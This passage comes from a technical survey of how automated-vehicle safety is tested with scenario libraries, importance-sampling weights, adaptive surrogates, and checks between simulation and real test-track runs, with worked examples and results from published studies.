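where P(S|x) is the probability that the surrogate fails in scenario x. The scenarios whose value exceeds a threshold form the library.

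Including exposure keeps the library from filling up with freak events. Feng and colleagues point out that any vehicle would fail in a meteor strike, but such a test reveals nothing useful about how well the vehicle drives. For a less extreme example, suppose the surrogate fails half the time in a cut-in that occurs once per million, and 1 per cent of the time in one that occurs once per thousand. The second cut-in is 20 times as valuable, although a search for the worst case would select the first.

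During testing, a program draws most scenarios from the library in proportion to their value. With a small probability, ε, it instead picks uniformly at random from the scenarios outside the library, because the system under test may fail where the surrogate does not. Feng and colleagues prove that with these outside draws, the weighted estimate is unbiased for any system. Without them, it is unbiased only if the system never fails outside the library.

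Feng and colleagues also show that the estimate's variance would be zero, and a single test drawn from the library would be enough, if the system's failure probability were a fixed multiple of the surrogate's in every scenario and the system never failed outside the library. No real vehicle meets these conditions, but the result shows that a poor surrogate makes testing less efficient without biasing the average. Feng and colleagues calibrate their surrogates on human driving because little data from automated vehicles was publicly available. They assume that well-developed automated vehicles behave like human drivers in basic ways, such as keeping a safe distance.

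### Three experiments with fixed libraries

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applies the procedure to three tasks. In the first, another car cuts in ahead of the vehicle, and the gap and speed difference at that moment define the scenario. The exposure for this task comes from 414,770 cut-ins recorded in Michigan. In the second, the vehicle has to change lanes between two other cars to reach a motorway exit. In the third, it follows a car that can change its acceleration every second for 30 seconds.

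The third task has too many combinations to examine one by one. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from repeated trials, to work out how likely each acceleration is to lead to a crash.

| | Cut-in | Motorway exit | Car following |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Gap below 1 m | Missing the exit | Gap of 1 m or less |
| Possible scenarios | 3,420 | 1.64 million | More than 10⁴⁹ |
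| Scenarios in the library | 184 | 1,895 | Generated step by step |
| Chance of an outside draw (ε) | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Required precision | ±30% | ±20% | ±20% |
| Tests with the library | 51 | 2,600 | 50 |
| Tests with random sampling | 96,300 | 660,000 | 18.75 million |

The libraries reduced the number of tests by factors of about 255 to 375,000. Feng and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to how well each surrogate matched the tested vehicle, but the rarity of failures also affects the reduction. The number of random tests needed for a precision of ±20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence is about 96 divided by the failure rate. The counts in the table therefore imply a failure rate of about 1.5 in 10,000 for the motorway exit and 5 in a million for car following. Random sampling would need 28 times as many tests for car following as for the motorway exit, regardless of the surrogate.

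All the tested vehicles were simulated driving models, and the low test counts give little chance of finding unexpected failures. On average, only 2.6 of the 51 cut-in tests came from the 3,236 scenarios outside the library, and about 7 per cent of such campaigns would include none. The estimate agreed with random sampling, so this vehicle presumably had few failures outside the library, but the 51 tests alone could not have established that.

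A single failure outside the library would also have inflated the estimate. Each outside scenario had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of being selected in each test. If the vehicle had failed in an outside scenario that accounts for 1 in 100,000 cut-ins, the failure would have had a weight of 0.65 and added 1.3 percentage points to the estimate. The true rate was around 0.05 per cent, judging by the number of random tests required.

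### Updating the surrogate during testing

A fixed library can be wrong in two ways. It can leave out scenarios in which the tested vehicle fails, and it can waste tests on scenarios that only trouble the surrogate. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an extension of the earlier work, reduce both errors by learning from the vehicle's results:

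1. The vehicle drives 50 initial scenarios, about half from the library and half chosen at random from outside it.
2. A statistical model uses the results to estimate how far the surrogate's failure probability is off in every scenario, including the untested ones, and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. The program corrects the surrogate, rebuilds the library and chooses the next test, usually the one it expects to reduce the variance most. It repeats this 50 times.
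4. The vehicle then drives new scenarios drawn from the final library, with a 10 per cent chance of an outside draw. The weighted results of these tests give the failure rate.

The statistical model, a form of Gaussian process regression, first sorts scenarios into those where the surrogate seems right and those where it seems wrong. Sorting helps because the surrogate's error can change abruptly between neighbouring scenarios. A vehicle might brake in time at a gap of 20 metres but crash at 18, and a model that assumes smooth changes would estimate the error poorly near that boundary.

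Feng and colleagues tested this on the same simulated cut-in task, but deliberately chose a surrogate that matched the vehicle poorly. To reach a precision of ±20 per cent, random sampling needed 190,000 tests and the fixed library needed 2,090. The adaptive method needed an average of 121 over 100 repetitions, and never more than the fixed library.

The first 100 of the 121 tests build the library, and only the last 21 measure the failure rate. On average, about two of those 21 come from outside the library. The adaptive method therefore depends even more on the final surrogate correctly predicting where the vehicle is safe.

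### Whether adapting reopens the circle

Once the vehicle's own results shape the library, its behaviour determines which scenarios it is tested on, which is circular selection by the definition used so far. But this need not bias the estimated failure rate, because the weights account for how often each scenario is drawn from the final library, however that library was built.

The first 100 tests can't be weighted this way because, in the adaptive rounds, the program usually picks the single most informative scenario, so there is no meaningful selection probability to divide by. Adding these results to the average would bring back the bias that the weights are meant to remove. Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating the rate from a separate set of tests.

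*Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* scores vehicles without weights. The score starts from a maximum, such as the number of scenarios generated, and drops by one point for every scenario the vehicle fails. If one search finds 50 failures in 1,000 scenarios and a better search finds 150, the same vehicle scores 950 with the first and 850 with the second. The score therefore depends on the search as well as the vehicle.

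*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) describes a surrogate that is trained on the vehicle's test results and predicts the risk of untested scenarios on a fine grid. The share of scenarios predicted to be hazardous serves as the safety estimate. If the surrogate misses a type of failure, the estimate misses it too. The share of hazardous grid points also differs from the failure rate on the road unless the calculation accounts for exposure, meaning how often each scenario occurs.

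Even with weights, coverage can be too thin to help in practice. In the cut-in experiments, every scenario could be selected, but most had far too small a chance to matter in a few dozen tests. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, reduce this problem by drawing a fixed share of tests, ε, directly from the natural distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/ε. With a share of 5 per cent, the largest possible weight is 20, so even a useless surrogate could not raise the number of tests much above 20 times what random sampling needs. Yang and colleagues use the weights to retrain their surrogates, but the same limit would apply to weights used to estimate a failure rate. They also note that this sampling will eventually reach every failure, though that may take far more tests than any realistic budget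 allows.

The weights can also be wrong because the assumed exposure is wrong. In the worked example, if the flagged cut-ins made up 2 per cent of traffic instead of 1 per cent, the true failure rate would be 0.298 per cent. A team using the old weights would still estimate 0.199 per cent on average, however many tests it ran.

The ego vehicle's driving could easily cause such an error. The Michigan recordings show how often other cars cut in at each distance in front of human drivers. Cars may cut in more often in front of an automated vehicle that keeps a larger gap, and an automated vehicle that drives more slowly changes the speed difference. The exposure then depends on the system under test, but the weights still describe traffic around human drivers, so weighting by recorded exposure cannot remove this dependence.

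### Whether critical scenarios transfer

How many tests a surrogate saves depends on whether the scenarios that defeat it also defeat the vehicle being tested. The two cut-in studies can be roughly compared, because they used the same simulated vehicle and the same recordings with different surrogates. The first used the Intelligent Driver Model and needed 51 tests to estimate the result to within ±30 per cent. It would have needed about 115 for ±20 per cent, since the number of tests is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error. The second used the Full Velocity Difference Model, another standard formula for following a car, and needed 2,090 tests for ±20 per cent.

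The choice between two textbook formulas therefore changed the amount of testing needed by a factor of about 18. The better surrogate did about as well without adaptation as the worse one did with it. The main benefit of adaptation is that testers don't need to know in advance which surrogate fits.

The lane-change experiment by Hauer and colleagues also suggests this, since system A easily passed the worst case found for system C. However, the cut-in studies measured the number of tests, not how much the failures of different systems overlap.

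Yang and colleagues measured the overlap more directly, but for agents in computer games and a simulated walking robot. They trained neural networks on one agent's results to predict failures, then checked the predictions against another agent's failures. The table gives the average precision, which is roughly the share of predicted failures that are real, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

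| Task | Trained on the tested agent | Trained on two other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Catching prey as a team | 0.151 | 0.081 and 0.074 |
| Moving to landmarks without colliding | 0.668 | 0.119 and 0.306 |
| Walking over obstacles | 0.214 | 0.182 and 0.123 |

Predictions based on another agent retained between 18 and 85 per cent of the score. Differences in design do not explain this range in any simple way. The best single transfer was between walking robots that used different control algorithms, and the worst was between game agents that differed only in version.

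These agents do not drive, so the percentages cannot be applied to vehicles. A direct test would run several driving functions through the same random sample of scenarios and count how many of each function's failures also occur with the others. If the overlap were small, a shared library would still allow unbiased estimates, but it would save few tests.

### Combining several surrogates

If no single surrogate is reliable, testers can use several and draw a share of the scenarios from the distribution each one suggests. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that if the tested vehicle has dangerous states that a surrogate lacks, a search based on that surrogate rarely reaches them and may underestimate the crash rate. Several surrogates together cover more of these states. They start without assuming which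 surrogate fits best, then use test results to increase the shares of those that predict the vehicle's crashes most accurately.

Including bad surrogates does limited harm. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses a known result to show that, with three surrogates in equal shares, the variance can be kept to at most three times what the best surrogate would have achieved alone. A team that does not know which surrogate is best may find this acceptable, since a wrong choice in the cut-in task made the result worse by a factor of 18.

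Reaching this limit requires correcting the estimate after the tests with a control variate, a second quantity that the team calculates from the surrogates and whose true average it already knows. The team subtracts this quantity from the weighted results and adds back its known average, so the correction introduces no bias. If the quantity and the results rise and fall together, the subtraction cancels much of the random variation. In simulated overtaking scenarios, Yang and colleagues needed roughly a tenth of the tests that weighting alone required.

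The calculation becomes unmanageable if it treats every moment of a scenario separately. With ten surrogates and ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, it would require about 10¹⁰² corrections. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the correction only at the few moments when another vehicle's behaviour could lead to a crash.

The 2025 experiments with game agents and walking robots also included mixtures of three surrogates. After 10,000 tests, the mixture predicted failures better in all three tasks than a single surrogate retrained on the results. In the landmark task, its average precision was 0.541, compared with 0.213 for the single surrogate. But one of the three surrogates had been trained on the tested agent, so the method mainly had to identify that surrogate. A developer testing new software has no such surrogate, and 10,000 tests would be far too many for a proving ground.

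A mixture of surrogates also cannot reveal a failure that none of them shares. If every surrogate is a car-following formula with perfect vision, adding another will not reveal that the vehicle under test fails to detect traffic cones. The estimate can include such failures only if some scenarios are drawn independently of every surrogate.

### Correcting the rate in continuous traffic

Recent work applies the same weights to whole journeys. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, place the tested vehicle in simulated traffic that normally behaves like real traffic. At every time step, a program identifies which surrounding vehicles could cause a crash. For each possible manoeuvre, the program multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would lead to a crash,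 using a model of human driving as the surrogate for the tested vehicle.

If any vehicle poses a risk, the program makes the most dangerous one more likely to carry out a risky manoeuvre. All the others continue to behave naturally. The weight of the journey is the product of the weights at each step:

W = Π p(uₖ|sₖ) / q(uₖ|sₖ)

Here sₖ is the traffic situation at step k, and uₖ is what the surrounding vehicles do next. Suppose a driver would swerve into the vehicle's lane once in 1,000 such situations, and the program raises this to once in ten. A crash after one such swerve is then weighted as one hundredth of a crash, and a crash after two such swerves on the same journey as one ten-thousandth.

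Multiplying many weights can make the estimate unstable. If 100 steps each had a weight of 1.1, the product would be almost 14,000. Leaving traffic unchanged at harmless moments keeps most weights at exactly 1.

*TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulation platform for this work, argues that predefined scenarios give unreliable crash rates because they do not follow the distribution of real traffic. This is true of unweighted scenarios, but the weighted libraries of Feng and colleagues are also predefined and do yield a crash rate. A better argument for simulating continuous traffic is that the tested vehicle's driving affects the situations it meets. If it lingers in another car's blind spot, it will face more dangerous lane changes, and these count towards its crash rate. Continuous simulation therefore addresses the problem of taking exposure from traffic around human drivers, provided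 the simulated drivers react realistically.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system drove about 3,500 simulated laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts, and a lap ended early if it crashed. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

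In a separate test in the same study, Autoware was run on cases chosen by difficulty and hit a pedestrian in 79 per cent of those where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. This result reveals a serious weakness, but without weights it cannot be used to estimate how often the system would hit pedestrians in traffic.

Autoware's crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception failures, because Liu and colleagues gave it the exact positions of all road users and bypassed its perception software. They also adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash statistics, so the close match between the simulated and recorded human crash rates (2.93 and 3.00 crashes per million miles) is not independent evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic. They call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges.

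Autoware was also an easy case for estimating a crash rate. At one crash every 332 miles, about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce 100 crashes. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles to produce as many. Its remaining crashes might also occur in situations where the human surrogate predicts no danger. The program leaves traffic at its natural frequency in those situations, so a few thousand laps could easily include none of these crashes.

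## Checking a simulation with scenarios it did not choose

Most of the methods described so far run in simulation, so their results depend on how closely the simulation matches the real vehicle. In the circular check described earlier, a team takes the scenarios that the simulation flagged as critical and repeats them on a test track. This can expose false alarms, but not failures that the simulation missed.

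### What the flagged scenarios leave out

Suppose a team has 1,000 concrete scenarios, and the real vehicle would fail 40 of them. The simulation flags 30 scenarios as failures, and the real vehicle would fail 24 of those.

| | Real vehicle fails | Real vehicle passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation flags a failure | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Simulation flags nothing | 16 | 954 | 970 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

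If the team repeats all 30 flagged scenarios on the track, it finds 80 per cent agreement. That figure uses only the first row of the table, so it would be the same whether the simulation had missed no failures or 200. Here the simulation missed 16 failures, which is 40 per cent of the total.

Agreement over all 1,000 scenarios would also be a poor measure, because a simulation that never flagged anything would reach 96 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent here.

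*SimFusion* (2026) describes a search that combines a fast simulator with a more detailed one. If a failure occurs only in the fast simulator, the search wastes some effort. It is more serious for the search to miss a failure that the detailed simulator would have shown.

To find missed failures, the team has to drive some scenarios that the simulation rated as harmless. A random sample of 97 of the 970 unflagged scenarios contains at least one of the 16 failures with probability

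1 − C(954, 97) / C(970, 97) ≈ 0.82

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios from n. On average, the sample contains 1.6 failures. Because the team drives one unflagged scenario in ten, each failure it finds stands for about ten in the whole group, so the estimate is rough. A sample without any failures is also weak reassurance. It would still be compatible with up to 28 hidden failures at 95 per cent confidence.

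Raising the chance of finding at least one failure to 95 per cent takes about 165 track tests, compared with 30 for the flagged scenarios. The team can reduce this number by sampling more heavily from scenarios that the simulated vehicle barely passed and weighting the results as in importance sampling. This helps if the missed failures are mostly near misses in the simulation. But if the simulation leaves out something like glare from a low sun, the real vehicle may fail in scenarios that the simulated one passed easily.

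In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated both safe and unsafe simulated cases on a track in California. In their scenario, an automated vehicle turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. The researchers ran these cases in a detailed virtual copy of the track, then repeated some of them with a real vehicle and a pedestrian dummy.

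Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track. The other 6.7 per cent were failures that the simulation missed, and checking only the unsafe cases could not have found them. Even a small percentage can matter, because safe cases usually far outnumber unsafe ones. At the same rate, the 970 unflagged scenarios in the example would contain 65 hidden failures.

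That calculation only illustrates the scale of the problem, because Fremont and colleagues studied a single manoeuvre and picked representative cases instead of drawing them at random. Repeated simulations of the same case also gave somewhat different results, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

### Separate scenarios for validation and approval

Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles*, avoid the loop by using two separate sets of scenarios. One set measures how far the simulation differs from the real vehicle. The other assesses the vehicle's safety in simulation. (Homologation is the official approval of a vehicle type.)

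The researchers demonstrated the method with a lane-keeping test from UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment. The vehicle has to follow a curve without crossing the lane markings while the driver's hands are briefly off the wheel. They had a real prototype and a simulation that included some real hardware. They used the regulation as a template and were not seeking approval for the prototype.

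Each scenario is defined by the speed v and the lateral acceleration v²/r needed to follow a curve of radius r. At 30 metres per second on a curve with a radius of 500 metres, this acceleration is 1.8 metres per second squared, or 72 per cent of the maximum of 2.5 that the study assumed. The result of each run is the smallest distance between the vehicle's outer edge and a lane marking, and the vehicle fails if this distance falls to zero.

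| | Validation scenarios | Approval scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure the simulation's error | Judge the vehicle |
| Who drives them | Real and simulated vehicle | Simulated vehicle only |
| Source | Planned in advance from road maps | Extracted from simulated drives |
| Number | 17 | 62 |
| Runs per scenario | From two to more than ten | One |

The researchers planned the validation scenarios before either vehicle drove them:

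1. They divided the range of possible scenarios into cells, each covering 10 km/h of speed and a tenth of the maximum lateral acceleration.
2. Using digital maps of a German motorway and a federal road, a program calculated which curves would produce each combination, and at what speed.
3. For each cell, the program kept the curve on which the conditions lasted longest.
4. The researchers then chose cells by hand to get long events and good coverage of the whole range.

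This choice does not depend on the simulation's results, so the scenarios can reveal errors in either direction. Riedmaier and colleagues decided against falsification for this step because it concentrates on a few critical scenarios and its feedback loop is hard to run on real roads.

The approval scenarios were meant to be realistic situations that nobody had planned. The simulated vehicle drove the same roads at arbitrary speeds, and a program extracted every stretch that met the test conditions for at least 4.5 seconds.

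The approval set partly depends on how the simulated vehicle drives. The program leaves out moments when the vehicle's own lateral acceleration reaches 3.3 metres per second squared, so the assessment could miss some of the worst driving of a vehicle that swerves hard in a curve. Both sets come from the same roads, so the study cannot show whether the measured error would be similar elsewhere.

### Carrying the model's error into the verdict

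For each validation scenario, Riedmaier and colleagues compared the full spread of results instead of the averages. Suppose three simulated runs come within 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28 metres of the lane marking, and three real runs come within 0.17, 0.25 and 0.33 metres. The real runs vary more, and one comes closer to the marking than any simulated run. Comparing only the averages, 0.24 and 0.25 metres, would miss this, and the simulation would seem accurate and slightly cautious.

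Comparing the runs in order of distance from the marking shows differences in both directions. In the closest run, the real vehicle came 0.03 metres nearer to the marking than the simulated one. In the other two, it stayed 0.01 and 0.05 metres further away. The method adds up the differences in each direction separately and divides by the number of runs, so this scenario has an optimistic error of 0.03/3 = 0.01 metres and a pessimistic error of (0.01 + 0.05)/3 = 0.02 metres. In general, the two errors are areas between the cumulative distribution curves of the simulated and real results, so they can also be calculated when the numbers of simulated and real runs differ.

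A linear regression on the validation scenarios then predicts the optimistic error for each approval scenario from its speed and lateral acceleration. Because this prediction is uncertain, the method adds a margin:

margin = t · s · √(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x)

Here s is the typical error that the regression leaves unexplained, X contains the validation scenarios, and x is the approval scenario. The factor t sets the confidence level and is about 2.1 for 95 per cent confidence with 17 validation scenarios. The margin grows as the approval scenario differs more from the conditions in which the researchers compared the two vehicles.

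The vehicle passes an approval scenario only if

simulated distance − predicted optimistic error − margin > 0

If the predicted error is 0.01 metres and the margin is 0.03 metres, a simulated distance of 0.05 metres passes, but 0.03 metres fails even though the simulated vehicle stayed in its lane.

### What the lane-keeping study found

The simulated vehicle drove worse than the real one. The real vehicle passed 16 of the 17 validation scenarios, and the simulated vehicle passed 10. The pessimistic errors were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 metres, while the largest optimistic error was 0.04 metres. The simulated vehicle passed 30 of the 62 approval scenarios, and allowing for the optimistic error changed only one of the 62 verdicts.

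The correction prevents a vehicle from passing because the simulation overestimated its safety. It does not correct for underestimates, so some of the 32 failures are probably false alarms. The simulation's developers used the results to start reducing its errors.

Only a scenario-by-scenario comparison can show whether the simulation missed a failure, because the totals of 16 and 10 passes fit two cases. If the real vehicle's one failure was in a scenario that the simulated vehicle also failed, the simulation gave six false alarms and missed no failures. Otherwise, it gave seven false alarms and missed one failure.

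The pass criterion was also lenient, because a validation scenario counted as passed if the vehicle stayed in its lane in at least half of the runs. Under a stricter rule, the real vehicle would have failed more scenarios.

The prediction intervals contained the errors from all but one of the validation scenarios, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had fitted the intervals to those same errors. In a follow-up, *Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles*, Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ran a better test by comparing the method's pass and fail decisions with the true results. They found that the method identified a systematic simulation error in several scenarios.

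Applying the method to traffic would be harder. Lane keeping on an empty road needs only two parameters, and the distance to the marking changes fairly smoothly with both. A cut-in may have five parameters, and a small change in one can turn a near miss into a collision. A linear error model would represent such an abrupt change poorly. Testing every combination of only three values per parameter would take 243 validation scenarios, and the team would have to drive each one several times with a real vehicle.

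### Starting from a real drive

A team can also repeat real drives in simulation. In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues recorded a prototype driving itself at 100 km/h as another car cut in from the left and braked. They converted the recording into a scenario, ran the same driving function through it in a simulator, and measured the error each step added.

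The largest problem came from the prototype's sensors, which placed the other car about 1.4 metres too far away. The simulator supplied the true position, so the driving function received a shorter distance than it had on the road and behaved differently. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, an offset of 1.4 metres changes TTC by 0.14 seconds. The more accurate input therefore made the simulation match the real test less closely. Wagner and colleagues propose a sensor model that reproduces the offset observed in that scenario.

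In their view, nobody can validate a simulation as a whole, but a team can verify it locally against a real drive and then vary that scenario slightly. The main uncertainty is how much the team can vary it before the verification no longer applies. An offset measured in one cut-in may be different at another distance or in rain, so a comparison with one drive cannot verify the simulation for every cut-in in the logical scenario.

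### Deciding where to run each test

Even with careful sampling, a team can drive only a small share of its scenarios with a real vehicle. In *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) cite a calculation in which a method reduced 10³¹ possible test cases to 120 million. At ten seconds each, these would still take about 38 years to drive. They therefore want to use simulation wherever its results are "sufficiently valid", meaning good enough for the purpose of the test.

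Testers often describe a set-up by its general type, such as software-in-the-loop, in which the real driving software runs in a simulated world. The type is too broad to show whether the results will be valid. One software-in-the-loop set-up may use a simple vehicle model that treats the two wheels of each axle as one, while another may model all four wheels. The simple model may be adequate for a gentle curve but not for a hard swerve.

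Steimle and colleagues assign test cases to test bench configurations, which specify every component and its settings. They first classify what each configuration provides, then match it to what the test case needs. They aim to automate this because experts currently make such choices by hand and often check the results by comparing graphs. The method still needs expert judgement for some of its inputs.

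Practitioners also judge a simulation's accuracy by its purpose. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, said that a simulation can be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. They named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as effects difficult or expensive to reproduce.

Assigning scenarios this way avoids the loop if the team bases its decision on the scenario itself. For example, it might send scenarios with a low sun to the track because the camera model handles glare badly. Sending only the scenarios that were most critical in simulation would bring the loop back.

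Other methods calculate how many tests to run in each environment. According to Riedmaier and colleagues, Böde and colleagues worked out the best split for given costs, assuming that the vehicle passes every test and the simulation proves valid. This gives a number of physical tests, but a team could use them all on flagged scenarios, so it still needs a rule for which scenarios to drive.

Checking each part of a simulation separately can miss errors in how the parts work together. A sensor model and a vehicle model may each match measurements, but a delay between them can still make the simulated vehicle brake too late. Schütt, Steimle and colleagues wrote in *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* that they knew of no established method for validating simulation models together with the mechanisms that connect them.

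### Comparing one simulator with another

Running a scenario in a second simulator is much cheaper than repeating it on a track. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, did this with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested a system that warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake. A pedestrian crossed a straight road from the right, and a search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

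The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all collisions or near misses. A scenario counted as a failure if the system also did not detect the pedestrian. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator.

| Simulator that chose the scenarios | Failures found | Also failures in the other simulator | Other scenarios | Failures in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 38 (22%) |
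| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 0 |

How often the simulators appear to agree depends on which one the scenarios came from. They gave the same verdict in 94 per cent of the scenarios from Pro-SiVIC, but in only 53 per cent of those from PreScan. A team that began with Pro-SiVIC could easily conclude that the simulators are interchangeable. Borg and colleagues found the 38 additional failures only because they also repeated the scenarios that PreScan had not counted as failures. Since the search had kept only near misses and collisions, the rate among ordinary scenarios could be different.

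The explanations for the failures also differed. The only conclusion both simulators supported was that the system performed badly when the car travelled at 72 km/h or more.

Time to collision was the least consistent of the three measures that guided the search. Its minimum differed between the two simulators by at least 3.5 seconds in 30 per cent of the scenarios from PreScan and 49 per cent of those from Pro-SiVIC, partly because the software recorded 4 seconds when its sensor did not detect the pedestrian. A filter based on minimum time to collision would therefore select very different scenarios in each simulator.

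### Why simulators can agree and still be wrong

Some methods use agreement between simulators to filter out false alarms. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes failures that occur in both. The combination predicted failures better than either simulator did alone, but these were failures on a "digital twin", which is also a simulation, built to copy a particular vehicle.

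Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use the second simulator during the search. Their program runs every road in two simulators and favours roads on which the lane-keeping system fails in both. To check the results, they ran the failing roads five times each in a third simulator and called a failure "valid" only if it occurred in all five runs.

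On average, 70 per cent of the failures were valid, compared with 65 per cent for the earlier two-simulator method and 47 per cent for searches in a single simulator. The share of valid failures varied widely between the systems under test. One pair of simulators reached 99 per cent for one lane-keeping system but only 25 per cent for another. Simulators that agree well for one driving function may therefore not agree well for the next.

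The third simulator checks only the failures that the search found, so the results do not show how many failures all the simulators miss. Favouring agreement between simulators can also steer the search away from a real failure that only one simulator is detailed enough to reproduce. *SimFusion* instead uses the more detailed of its two simulators whenever they are likely to give different results.

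Simulators can also share errors. Two of the three simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used were built with the same game engine, Unity, and both model vehicles as rigid bodies. Even simulators from different companies may rely on similar sensor models or leave out the same effects.

Suppose two simulators each miss 16 of the 40 real failures in the first example. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss a given failure is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so about six of the 40 will go undetected. But if neither simulator models glare, and glare causes 12 of the 16 failures that each one misses, both will miss those 12, and the second simulator can find at most four of the failures that the first one missed.

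A test with a real vehicle is stronger evidence because real glare affects the camera whether or not anyone thought to model it. This advantage is limited to the conditions of the test, so a run on a dry, overcast day would not reveal those 12 failures either. A pedestrian dummy may also look different to the sensors than a person does.

### Evidence from physical vehicles

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated which parts of a simulation cause the differences. They used a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor on two indoor tracks with obstacles. Two driving systems, one modular and one end-to-end, drove in four set-ups:

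- **Software-in-the-loop.** The car, its sensors and the track were all simulated.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop.** The real car moved, but the driving system received simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality.** The real car used its real sensors, and the researchers inserted virtual objects into the sensor data.
- **Real world.** The car, sensors and obstacles were all real.

Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only one of the three substitutes that reproduced the real failures. Errors in what the driving system saw affected its behaviour more than errors in how the car responded to steering and throttle. Validation scenarios that vary only speeds and distances could miss the more important differences, so teams should vary lighting and backgrounds too. The experiment used a model car at low speed indoors, so the relative importance of the two kinds of error may differ for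 a full-size car on a motorway, where tyre grip and braking matter more.

There is still little evidence on how often simulated and real tests reach the same verdict. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

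More realistic sensor data do not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. According to the review, a better image may leave the vehicle's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the verdict when the vehicle is close to a braking threshold. The review calls for pairing simulated and physical runs and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail, separately for routine and borderline scenarios.

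It also recommends comparing different ways of choosing physical tests under a fixed budget. An adaptive method picks each test to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible, while a simpler method picks tests at random or for coverage. A fair comparison requires results from physical tests that neither method helped to choose. Otherwise, an adaptive method that relies on the simulation's predictions could miss the same failures as the simulation and still appear to work well.

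## Assembling a test set and auditing its independence

A fair check of a simulation needs scenarios that the simulation did not choose, and a fair test of a driving function needs scenarios that the function did not choose. But every source of scenarios depends on something. A team therefore has to match each source to the conclusion it wants to draw, and keep records that let an outsider check the match. The work has six steps:

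1. State the claim that the tests should support.
2. Record whose performance selected each scenario.
3. Combine sources that depend on different things.
4. Fix the pass criterion and the number of tests before the first run.
5. Hold back scenarios that the developers have not seen.
6. Repeat the selection after the software changes.

### Starting from the claim

The claim "the function is safe in critical cut-ins" is too vague to test. "Version 3 collides in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cut-ins that occur on German motorways in dry weather" can be tested because it specifies the software, the traffic and the limit. Since this claim is about a rate, testing it requires a sample of scenarios that reflects exposure, or one weighted to correct for how the scenarios were selected. A claim such as "version 3 no longer brakes late when a motorcycle cuts in" needs targeted tests instead.

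*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) relates this to an older distinction in software engineering. In debug testing, engineers look for faults to repair and choose inputs that seem likely to reveal them. In acceptance testing, they judge whether the product is good enough to release, usually with inputs drawn as often as they would occur in use. Scenario-based testing is closer to debug testing, but it can still estimate risk if the team knows how often each type of scenario occurs and how often each set of parameter values occurs within it.

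The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress towards safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure on average only once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing ten such faults prevents one failure every 500 years. Repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 100 failures in the same period. This comparison treats all failures as equally severe, which they are not in traffic. Also, a fleet of 5,000 vehicles in constant use would have a failure from a 5,000-year fault about once a year.

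### Recording where each scenario came from

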